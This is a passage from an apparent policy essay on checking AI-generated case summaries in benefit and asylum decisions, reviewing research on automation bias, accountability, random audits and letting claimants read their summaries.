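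Writing for two minutes on each of six cases would take the caseworker 12 minutes a day, about 3 per cent of her time. She might paste in a sentence from the summary, or the software might draft the reason too. She couldn't do that if she had to name on the form the strongest evidence against her decision and the page it is on. To refuse the disability claim, she would have to look for something like the physiotherapist's note. To test the two-way rule, an office could apply it in a random half of its teams and plant a few faulty summaries in both halves.

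### Accountability in advance

People may also check more carefully if they know beforehand that they will have to explain themselves. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to justify their accuracy or overall performance made fewer errors from relying on the aid. Holding students accountable for other things, such as speed, didn't reduce these errors. Holding caseworkers accountable mainly for the number of claims they close may therefore not reduce them either.

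*Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews decades of experiments and concludes that accountability encourages self-critical thought mainly when people learn of it before they decide and don't know their audience's view. People who know that view tend to conform to it. A supervisor known to favour consistency with the tool could therefore make over-reliance worse.

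Busuioc and Alon-Barkat have designed a test that is closer to government work. In *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, they repeat their Dutch teacher experiment and tell some participants, chosen at random, in advance that they will be held accountable. The abstract describes the design but gives no findings. The experiment should show whether accountability reduces selective adherence, but not whether it makes people look further into a file for evidence, because participants see all the evidence on one screen.

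The time required depends on how many decisions supervisors ask about. If a supervisor and a caseworker discuss one case in 20 for 15 minutes, each spends an average of 45 seconds per case.

### Random checks against the full file

Random checks can measure the tool's accuracy and keep officials alert. Alertness matters because people are bad at finding rare faults. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered images for a target object. They missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. As a summary tool becomes more reliable, its errors become rarer, so checking for them becomes more like searching for the rare objects.

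In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated industrial plant with software that diagnosed faults. Students who had seen the software make mistakes during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been warned about mistakes. They still didn't reliably reject a wrong diagnosis, so planting errors in training seems to improve checking without guaranteeing that people act on what they find.

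Checking a random sample of summaries can measure how often the tool fails, and can take far less time than the tool saves. Suppose an asylum office produces 2,500 summaries a month and saves 23 minutes on each, or about 960 hours. If specialists compare a random 100 with the full transcripts and take 72 minutes on each, they use 120 hours, an eighth of the time saved. If 22 of the 100 fail, the true failure rate is probably between 14 and 30 per cent, which is worse than in the Home Office pilot, where 9 per cent of summaries were withdrawn. The checks would come too late for most people whose summaries were wrong, unless the office reopened similar cases.

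### Showing the summary to the person concerned

The best evidence for this remedy comes from medicine, where many US patients can read their doctors' notes. Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes*, surveyed 22,889 patients who had read at least one note in the past year. About 21 per cent reported a mistake, and 42 per cent of those considered it serious. The researchers didn't check the reported mistakes against the facts, and patients with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Still, the patients checked their notes for free and knew things about themselves that an auditor couldn't find in the file.

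Doctors had feared that patients' questions would take up their time. *Inviting Patients to Read Their Doctors' Notes* (Delbanco and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier trial with 105 primary care doctors. At each site, at most 5 per cent of doctors reported longer visits and at most 8 per cent spent more time on questions between visits.

Benefit claimants have a stronger motive than patients to dispute a sentence that is accurate but doesn't help their case, so an office should expect more replies, some of them wrong. It could limit the work by asking only one question, such as whether the summary leaves out anything important about how far the claimant can walk. The claimant with the spinal condition could answer in one line about the hour she spends lying down. Staff would need only a few minutes to read the reply and find the relevant page, but the claim might have to wait two weeks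 for it. Claimants who read poorly or are too ill to answer would need a phone call instead.
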